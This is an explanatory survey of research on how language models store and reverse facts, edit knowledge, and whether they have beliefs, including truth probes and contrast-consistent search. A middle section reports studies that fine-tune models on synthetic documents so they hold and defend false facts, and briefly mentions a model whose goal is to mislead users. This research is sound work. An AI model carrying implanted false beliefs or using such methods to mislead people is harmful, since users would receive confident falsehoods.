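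Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and used only pairs that it had already got right in one direction. GPT-4's developers might also have trained it to avoid revealing information about private people. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

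Reversing a fact can require changing the relation as well as swapping the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as A R B and its reversal as B R⁻¹ A, where R is a relation and R⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" reverses to "Paris contains the Eiffel Tower". A model that concluded that Paris is in the Eiffel Tower would be making a different mistake from one that failed to infer the correct reversal.

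The models failed even though they understood inverse relations. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about a person into the prompt with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed at least 96% of the facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study with artificial facts, likewise traces the failure to the order of the training text and reports that it largely disappears when models are trained on facts in both orders.

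### Why the same step is easy in a prompt

Training on the sentence "A is B" adjusts the parameters to raise

log P(A) + log P(B | "A is")

Only the second term connects the two names, and it rewards the model for predicting B from A. The reverse question depends on P(A | "B is"), which doesn't appear in the sum. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each adjustment may therefore change how the model processes A, so that it leads to B, without changing how the model processes B. They call the adjustment myopic because it doesn't account for what the model might have to predict later.

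*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores its facts in one matrix. One block of the matrix holds the forward associations, and another would have to hold the reverse ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question gets the same score as every wrong one. On reversed questions, GPT-3 similarly ranked the right name no higher than a random one.

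When the sentence is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a stored link from B to A, because it can use attention to find the name next to the description. This skill works for any pair of names, unlike a stored association, which works only for the pair and direction covered in training.

If the training objective causes the failure, a different objective should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, which was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals. They also point out that training on the whole internet would not solve the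 problem, because most facts are rare. A model will have seen the Eiffel Tower and Paris mentioned in both orders thousands of times, so famous examples tend to hide the failure.

### Latent learning

The reversal curse may be one case of a more general limitation. In the 1920s and 1940s, psychologists let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore mazes containing food and water. The rats ignored both, but when the experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the food or water. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability. A network learns what its training task makes explicit, but often can't use what the same experience only implies.

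Their simplest illustration uses the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". They predicted the following pattern for a model trained on that sentence:

| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The three successes show that the model has stored the fact and can reverse a fact of this kind, but it fails only when it has to both recall the fact and reverse it.

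To show that this goes beyond reversals, they trained small models from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's full definition, others gave a message and its encoding, and some gave both. For certain codebooks, they left a few symbols out of every training message but kept them in the definitions. The trained models could recite these definitions, and could encode the omitted symbols when the definition was in the prompt. When asked to encode those symbols from memory, they got almost nothing right. The models resemble Ryle's student, who accepts a rule but can't apply it, except that they can apply the rule easily when it is in the prompt.

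The paper also includes a version of the rats' maze. Agents practised finding 15 of the 20 objects in a maze and passed the other five many times on the way. When later told to find those five, they did much worse, and some of their success came from wandering until they found the object.

Lampinen and colleagues tried a remedy modelled on episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Before the model answered, they placed a relevant training document in its prompt, usually among several irrelevant ones. The model then did very well on the reversals and codebooks it had previously failed. Irrelevant documents alone had little effect, so the benefit didn't come from having more text. In the maze, retrieval helped, but the agents were still far from perfect. The benefit of retrieval also depended on the model having learned to use its prompt. When no training document showed a fact together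 with its reversal, the model answered only about 12% of reversed questions correctly, even with retrieval.

The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiment shows what a good memory could do but not how a model would find the right document, which may be the hardest part.

Some apparent successes at drawing consequences can be explained more simply by association. A model that has never read that eagles have wings may still generate that statement because it associates eagles with birds and birds with wings. Lampinen and colleagues' models did fairly well even on reversals when tested on artificial facts with strong associations like these. They did worse when the researchers chose wrong answers with similar associations. A test of whether a model reasons from a fact should therefore include wrong answers that association alone would favor.

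### Reasoning its way to an implied fact

A model might be able to do its own retrieval by writing down what it remembers before it answers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on documents with facts like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but about invented categories and in made-up words. Next, they showed it a few examples of a model recalling related facts, questioning itself and checking candidate answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on 974 questions.

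On syllogisms, such as concluding that dogs are warm-blooded, the model did about as well from memory as a model with all the training documents in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of invented facts that the model had not been trained to reason about. Data augmentation, in which another model works out the consequences in advance and adds them to the training text, did not help with the second set. It supplies particular conclusions rather than teaching the model how to reach them.

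Reversals remained difficult when no chain of other facts led to the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with 30 of Berglund's fictional celebrities, whose names had always come before their descriptions in the model's training text. Given a description, the model had to produce the name. Without reasoning, it failed even with 16 attempts. With reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and more attempts helped, but its first answer was usually wrong.

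One of the model's successes shows how it got around the problem. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled names one at a time and checked each person's description. It rejected Cassidy Hammond, the architect of a floating city, and Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards, and continued through a long list of others. Each check went from a name to a description, the direction the model had learned, so it never had to reverse a fact.

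This works only if the model comes up with the right name and then recalls that person's description correctly, and models often fail at the second step. The experiment also made the first step easier, because part of the training had the model produce random names from a list of 120. A model can feasibly go through 120 candidates, but not everyone mentioned on the internet.

### One fact or two?

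If a change in training makes a model answer in both directions, the model might have one record of the fact that serves both questions, or it might have acquired a second record. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such changes. In the first, masked training, a model fills gaps using the words on both sides. In the second, an ordinary model reads a copy of a sentence with gaps in it and then predicts the complete sentence. Most training facts appeared in both orders, and the researchers tested reversals of facts that had appeared in only one.

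| Kind of fact | Masked training | Ordinary model with gapped copies | Either, if the first item is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column helps explain why the fix works. When training hides "Daphne Barrington" in a sentence about the director of *A Journey Through Time*, the model has to get from the description to the name, so it is being trained on the reversed question. When this was left out of training, accuracy fell to zero.

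They then compared hidden states at the point where the model was about to give its answer. If the model used one record for both directions, a fact and its reversal should have more similar hidden states than two unrelated facts, even though the answers differ. The states were still far apart. A linear probe also failed to find a distinctive step from a fact to its reversal. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for the reversal from the state for the fact, and used the probe to try to distinguish the result from the difference between two separate facts. The probe couldn't distinguish a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact in the ordinary model, and mostly couldn't distinguish it from a switch to another fact about the same person in the masked model.

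They infer that the models store two entries. The evidence is suggestive, but it relies on similarity and covers only linear structure, so they could have missed a shared record that the model reads in a more complicated way. A more convincing test would be to alter the forward fact and see whether the reversed answer changes too. According to Berglund and colleagues, the edits that Meng's group made to individual facts did not work in both directions, which also suggests separate records, at least in models without these cures.

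On the tool reading, two records of a fact are as good as one, provided that each works. They are more of a problem on the agent reading, because one can change without the other. A model might learn that somebody else directed *A Journey Through Time* and still describe Daphne Barrington as its director.

### The ripple effects of an edit

When researchers change a fact in a trained model, they can see how far the consequences spread. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test with thousands of edits, most of them to facts about people, places and organizations. In one, they give the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and check six things:

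| What they check | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Indirect descriptions | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other names | So does Prince Roger Nelson |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same |

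They counted only edits that worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, methods that changed the parameters averaged between 38% and 66% across the six checks. Accuracy was at least 86.8% on the check for other names and much lower on most of the other checks. On GPT-J, Meng's method got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more connections to update. The sibling relation runs both ways, so the first row of the table is also a kind of reversal.

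When the models failed, they rarely gave the old answer. In at least 68% of the failures that the team examined, the model either declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. The edit had changed the model's answers about related facts without making them consistent with the new fact.

A much simpler method did best. Cohen and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat Meng's method by 29 percentage points on average. So for edited facts too, models drew more consequences from a fact in the prompt than from one in the parameters.

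Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) reports that logical generalization is hardest, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that questions combining two facts are, and that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. Both could be right, because the answer depends on the editing method. In Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2, one method did better on logical consequences than on combinations of facts, and Meng's method did the reverse.

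It isn't always clear what an edit should change. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify whether somebody moved it or Gustave Eiffel built it there, and the answers to many other questions depend on which is true.

### How deeply do models believe an implanted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deal with this problem by implanting a whole story instead of a sentence. They wrote a description of a world in which, for example, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, with background, supporting reasons and some implications. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt, the best of 20,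 and with direct edits to the model's parameters.

They wanted to know whether a model really believed the fact or only repeated it, and they used three measures of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** The model uses the fact in other tasks. Asked to write code for a smart oven, it should set 450°F. Asked to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, it should allow for hotter ovens.
- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the fact when told that its training included something false, when asked to find errors in a text, or when another model argues against it over four turns.
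- **Internal representations.** A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the implanted fact as true.

The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Direct edits did badly throughout. The prompted models used the fact in other tasks but often gave it up under pressure. The models trained on documents used the fact widely and usually defended it, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. They did worst with facts that contradict basic science. The model trained on the gravity claim applied the inverse cube law in physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

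On the agent reading, using a claim in calculations while rejecting it on inspection is a clear failure. The probe results are harder to interpret. The ordinary probe also classified most prompted facts as true, even though the prompted models soon abandoned them, so passing this test doesn't show deep belief. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended, and three out of five set before. The probes might also have detected the others for reasons besides disbelief, such as odd phrasing in the synthetic documents.

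The fine-tuned models did draw distant consequences, which seems to contradict the work on ripple effects, but the documents had spelled out some of those consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that it was important for the documents to be varied, and that training on paraphrases alone generalized less well. This fits Lampinen's account, in which a model uses a fact more widely if the fact appeared in many roles in its training data. However, the smart-oven task was quite unlike the documents, so the models weren't just repeating their training text.

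Robustness is also an uncertain sign that an agent believes something. A baker with sound beliefs about ovens should change her mind when somebody shows her that 450°F would burn a cake. A model that sticks to a claim against every argument may believe it deeply, or it may be bad at weighing evidence.

In a follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the same effect from a fact in the prompt. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked place. They then put a new false fact there and counted how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model scored low mainly because it reasonably cited the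 prompt. When challenged, the trained model abandoned the false fact more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's hidden states. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly appeared in the trained model. They also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the scores on several tests, but they warn that it made the scores harder to trust, because the model had been trained to produce the behaviour they were using as evidence of belief.

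### A single pass, or the model with its written reasoning?

Most of the early tests used a model's immediate answer. Models were already good at drawing consequences from facts in the prompt, and a model that can write before it answers can do the same with a stored fact by first writing it down.

In *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested recall and reasoning separately in small models. They wrote short stories, such as one about which days Tom went fishing. They trained some models on whole stories and others on the same stories split into single sentences, each in its own document. To answer a question, a model had to write out the whole story and then reason about it. Models trained on single sentences did much worse because they recalled the stories incorrectly. When they recalled a story correctly, they reasoned about it as well as the models trained on whole stories.

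Language models of late 2026 carry out long mathematical proofs, which takes a great deal of systematic reasoning, so the failures in this section can't show that they are incapable of such reasoning. A model can be excellent at proofs and still poor at answering reversed questions about obscure people. In a proof, the premises and every earlier step are in the text the model is working from, whereas a reversed question requires it to recall a fact from its parameters in the opposite direction from the one it learned.

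Whether we should assess a model's immediate answers or the answers it gives after reasoning depends on the claim. If an engineer plans to use a model that answers immediately, its immediate answers show how well it can use its stored facts in that job. If the question is whether the model knows a fact as an agent would, we should let it reason first, as we let people think. The model generates the written reasoning from its own parameters, so the reasoning adds no outside information. It is less clear whether answers that rely on retrieved documents should count. A person who has to look something up did not know it, but the model had already been trained on the retrieved documents in Lampinen's work, which makes them more like memories than like an encyclopedia.

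Letting a model think doesn't remove every difficulty. Slocum and colleagues gave a fine-tuned reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to examine its implanted beliefs critically, and it rarely abandoned them. In the cake example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still settled on 450°F. Writing helps a model work out what follows from a fact, but it did little to help this model resolve a conflict between facts. Newer models may do this better. The traveller who lands in Rome and wants to see the Eiffel Tower before dinner presents another difficulty. Her message names the tower, so the model can recall the city in the direction it learned, but it has to identify the city as relevant without being asked.

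### Do people have the same trouble?

People find it harder to recall things, such as the alphabet, backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues mention research on this but know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's. An experiment on simple associations is evidence of a real difference between people and models. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, participants learned which of two pictures to choose after seeing a third. In some cases, they had to choose picture B after picture A, but choosing A after B was wrong. They made more mistakes in these cases than in cases without such a conflict, apparently because learning to go from A to B had also inclined them to go from B to A. This happened even when a one-second gap separated the pictures.

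Comparing people with GPT-3 isn't quite fair. A person who hears a sentence holds both halves in mind at once and may think about it again later, which is more like a model reading its prompt than having its parameters adjusted. Lampinen and colleagues cite studies in which damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for remembering events, impaired latent learning in some cases. The human advantage may therefore depend partly on a kind of memory that a language model lacks unless somebody adds it.

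People sometimes use the same workaround as Gemini. A woman trying to say which of her friends has a birthday in early July may have to go through them one by one, although she could give any friend's birthday at once if asked. We wouldn't say that she didn't know. But if she learns that she had one of the dates wrong, she will correct her answer to both questions, whereas a model with a separate record for each direction might correct only one.

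## Should a language model be judged as a reasoner with beliefs?

If a chatbot places the Eiffel Tower in Paris in one answer and in Rome in the next, people will criticize it as inconsistent. The criticism is fair only if the model is responsible for its contradictions, as an agent is and a database is not. In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists ask which models, if any, we should hold responsible in this way.

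They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a rule that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such rule applies to it. They focus on coherence norms, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its negation. These norms apply to beliefs, so a model can break them only if it has beliefs.

### Representing the world without believing anything

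Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that models have beliefs, which is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. They object that we can learn about the world from things that know nothing. For example, we can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing. They then grant that a model's hidden states represent the world, and ask what else a belief requires.

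They answer that a belief is supposed to be true. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, it doesn't matter that you aren't. But if you believe it, your belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives you confidence in the kitchen.

Training on next-token prediction favours whatever hidden states help to predict the text, so it doesn't set this standard. If a model predicts best by using a simplified and partly false picture of the world, nothing is wrong with that picture by the standard of its training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained only in this way generally has no beliefs, even if it contains a world model, and is therefore arational.

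Further training can give a chatbot's hidden states the function of being true, for example when people rate its answers partly for truthfulness. A camera that gives a model current information about its surroundings might do the same. So might training on text that developers chose because it was true, though text that just happened to be mostly true would not be enough.

Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they believe, so ratings may connect a model too loosely to the truth. They note that philosophers have a similar worry about human perception, which might connect us only to how things appear. But the worry is more pressing for chatbots, because an evaluation simulator, which predicts what its raters will think, could earn the same ratings.

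If a model aims at the truth, it should be coherent, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Without that aim, it is hard to see why a model should be coherent. Unlike the world people learn from, which contains no contradictions, the text models learn from is full of them, so a model that reproduced them would be doing what its first stage of training rewarded.

This makes a chatbot's contradictions hard to interpret, because they might be failures of rationality or successes at modelling the training text. To tell these apart, the same researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. The researchers take this largely as a sign that the norms have an effect, although a model that merely learned the statistics of its training text would presumably show the same pattern.

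### How strongly does a model believe something?

People believe some things more firmly than others. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model's probabilities aren't credences, because they describe how likely each token is to come next rather than how likely a claim is to be true. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get credences from these probabilities.

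They start with the probability that the model continues "Is it the case that p?" with "yes". This is too low as a measure of credence, because a model can also agree by saying "indeed", or it can avoid the question. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives as(p), and of all the ways of disagreeing, which gives ds(p). The credence is

cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p))

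Suppose a model is asked "Is it the case that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, other ways of agreeing 0.12 and all ways of disagreeing 0.08. The remaining 0.20 goes to evasive answers, which the formula ignores. The model's credence is (0.60 + 0.12) ÷ (0.60 + 0.12 + 0.08) = 0.9.

The formula does not force the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a norm that a model may fail to meet, and defend it with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The argument uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between a person's credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The table compares two people. One has a credence of 0.8 that the tower is in Paris and 0.6 that it is not, and the other has credences of 0.6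 and 0.4.

| Credence that it is in Paris | Credence that it is not | Score if it is in Paris | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Joyce proved that for any set of credences (degrees of belief) that breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to obey the rules. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, this applies to models trained for truthfulness but not to models trained only to predict text.

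The formula gives a number for both kinds of model, so it can't show that a model has beliefs. It also takes the model's answers at face value. A model that tends to say "yes" to everything, like the small one that affirmed every conclusion in a set of logic problems, would appear confident of almost anything. Hofweber and colleagues say their formula measures only revealed belief and would not work for a model that lies.

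### Does predicting text rule out belief?

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a language model on its own doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes his argument. Shanahan accepts that such a model stores knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda is figurative. He thinks belief in the full sense requires being able to tell truth from falsehood, and that whatever mechanisms a model uses to predict words can't be sensitive to whether the words are true.

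Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about her profits, yet she has beliefs about companies because those beliefs help her make money. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. For example, a model will do better at continuing a physics textbook if it gets the physics right. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same philosophers add that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things.

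The reply shows only that predictors could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite models of evolution in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and others in which a creature does better by acting without learning about its surroundings. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

Hofweber and colleagues' comparison with evolution also raises a problem for their view. If a state should be judged by what the process that shaped it ultimately rewarded, human beliefs should be judged by reproductive success. One could reply that evolution gave our beliefs the function of being true because true beliefs helped our ancestors survive. But then training a model to predict text could give some of its states the same function, wherever truth helps prediction. The line between models trained only on text and models trained for truthfulness would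 then be less sharp than Hofweber and colleagues suggest.

### Whose beliefs are they?

A model trained on text by many people might represent beliefs without having any of its own. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe.

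Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small language model on them without labelling the authors. The articles the model then wrote contradicted each other, but each read like one author's work. Of these articles, 31% fitted an author who believed A, 33% fitted an author who believed B, and the other 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from a hidden state partway through an article. When Andreas started the model from the average hidden state for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

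The model's hidden states therefore represented a set of beliefs and guided what it wrote, but the beliefs were those of the author it was imitating. Andreas denies that the model as a whole had any view about the toy world, and he expects the same to be true of any model trained on text by people who disagree with each other.

Models can also keep several people's beliefs separate. Andreas had a version of GPT-3 continue a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate if the story described Pat as a physicist, but that the ball would land first if Pat had never seen the demonstration, and in the second case it added that the prediction was incorrect.

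Suppose a model is continuing a letter from a child who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in London. It should write "London", but that wouldn't show that the model believes the tower is there. So it isn't clear why writing "Paris" in the style of a guidebook should show that the model believes the tower is in Paris.

The problem is less severe for chatbots, because their developers train them to answer as one fairly constant character, a helpful and truthful assistant. We could credit that character with beliefs and check whether they are coherent. But it would still be unclear whether those beliefs belonged to the model itself or to just another character it imitates.

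### Saying and doing

We usually learn what people believe from what they do as well as what they say. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, thinks chatbots fail this test. He grants that they have knowledge in roughly the sense that a book does, but denies that they act on it.

His main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including some that many amateurs don't know. It also plays fairly well, until it makes an illegal move. Broersen argues that its play comes from the games in its training text, its account of the rules comes from texts about the rules, and no mechanism connects the two. When the two agree, it is because the people who wrote the texts knew the rules and followed them.

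Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but report games in which the players followed the real ones. The model would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in its training would signal a conflict. Since training on text allows this, he thinks the disconnect is fundamental and more training can only hide it.

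The thought experiment shows that prediction doesn't guarantee a connection between what a model says and what it does, but it doesn't show that ordinary models lack one. In real books the games follow the rules, so a model might predict both better by using the same representation for both. There is also evidence of a connection in other cases. The models that learned from documents that cakes bake at 450°F also set that temperature when they wrote code for an oven. People who know the rules of chess occasionally make illegal moves too, and we treat those moves as oversights rather than as evidence that they don't know the rules.

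In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositions to act as essential to belief. Interpretationism, one tradition in philosophy, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its complex behaviour. On this view, believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris means being disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if the tower were in Paris, so nothing can have beliefs without also having desires.

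Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text doesn't rule out having beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. They also think that recent coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors, provide striking new evidence. These agents break a task into steps, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation of this behavior is that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

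Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons for caution, and they leave the question open. A user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the different stages of training may leave the agent with competing tendencies rather than a unified set of goals. The first two seem weaker than the third, since employees also get their tasks from someone else, and a developer could let an agent keep notes between sessions. But if an agent's behaviour is too incoherent to reveal what it wants, it won't reveal what it believes either.

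### Four standards for a belief

Economists sometimes measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts. This won't work for language models, which can't receive money and might not be motivated by it, but researchers can inspect and change everything inside an open model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the hidden states, asking whether a model internally marks claims as true or false and uses those marks to produce its text. The better such a representation meets their four standards, the more it is like a belief. The last column of the table gives examples of other things that could meet each standard.

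| Standard | What it requires | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | A record of what scientists accept |
| Coherence | A claim and its negation get opposite verdicts, rewordings get the same verdict, and combined claims get verdicts that fit their parts | A record of what is true in an imaginary world |
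| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject, from cities to numbers | A record of how widely people accept a claim |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | A record of what the user wants to hear |

Accuracy is a sensible place to start, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on questions they can already answer, where the truth coincides with what textbooks say and with what is easy to verify online. A probe could track any of these, and researchers would notice the difference only on disputed questions, where they most need the probe.

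The probes tested in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* could tell many true statements from false ones, but they were probably not detecting the model's representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes for this task and tested them on subjects not seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA-30B, and the probes got 81–83% right on scientific facts. When "not" was inserted into some of the same statements, accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Even after further training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes got only 53–60% of the negated facts right.

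A test of coherence would have caught this failure, because it compares the verdicts on a claim and its negation. It also doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident in both answers. Coherence alone is not enough, however, because consistent beliefs can all be false.

Herrmann and Levinstein justify uniformity mainly by its convenience. If a model marks truth in the same way for every subject, researchers can decode its beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers themselves. There is some evidence that models aren't uniform in this way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities can change when the statements contain a negation. It is also hard to see why the way a model stores arithmetic should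 affect whether it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model without uniformity might track the truth piecemeal, but say it wouldn't have a single representation of belief.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a belief by pushing the corresponding hidden state from "true" towards "false" and checking whether the model's advice gets worse in the way it would if the model no longer held that belief. For example, if they do this to the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", a model that had recommended an umbrella for a walk in the rain might instead recommend holding up a newspaper. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to mislead users also benefits from true beliefs, but it will use them differently from a model whose goal is to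 help.

### Searching for beliefs by their coherence

Before Herrmann and Levinstein set out their standards, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's beliefs using coherence alone. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, they introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. They reasoned that truth obeys the laws of logic and that few other features of a hidden state would.

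The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question gives two texts, x⁺, which ends with the answer "Yes", and x⁻, which ends with "No". The researchers run both through the model and save the hidden states. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. They then train a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimize the average over all questions of

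L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors making one of the two probabilities small. The probe is trained without any correct answers, and it classifies a question as "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring "yes" or "no". A probe trained on the correct answers scored 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes", so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which means the method can't score below 50%.

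Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, and let h(q) be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the others. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Substituting this into the loss gives [h(q) − h(q)]² for the first term, which is 0. The second term is also 0, because the smaller of the two probabilities is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, and the probe's prediction for each question is h(q).

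For example, suppose that somebody adds the word "shed" to two questions and "banana" to two others, and let h be 1 for "shed".

| Question | Added word | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's verdict | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris? | shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Colosseum in Paris? | shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is the Louvre in Paris? | banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
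| Is Big Ben in Paris? | banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

This probe has a perfect loss and gets half the answers right. A probe that tracked the truth would have the same loss, so the loss is no reason to prefer it. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce the "shed" probe, or that a linear probe could compute it from the hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues tested that experimentally.

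Researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. This worked well until they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each review, when accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "banana" from "shed" perfectly. Two simpler methods that ignore coherence did the same, which suggests that all three methods find whatever feature stands out most.

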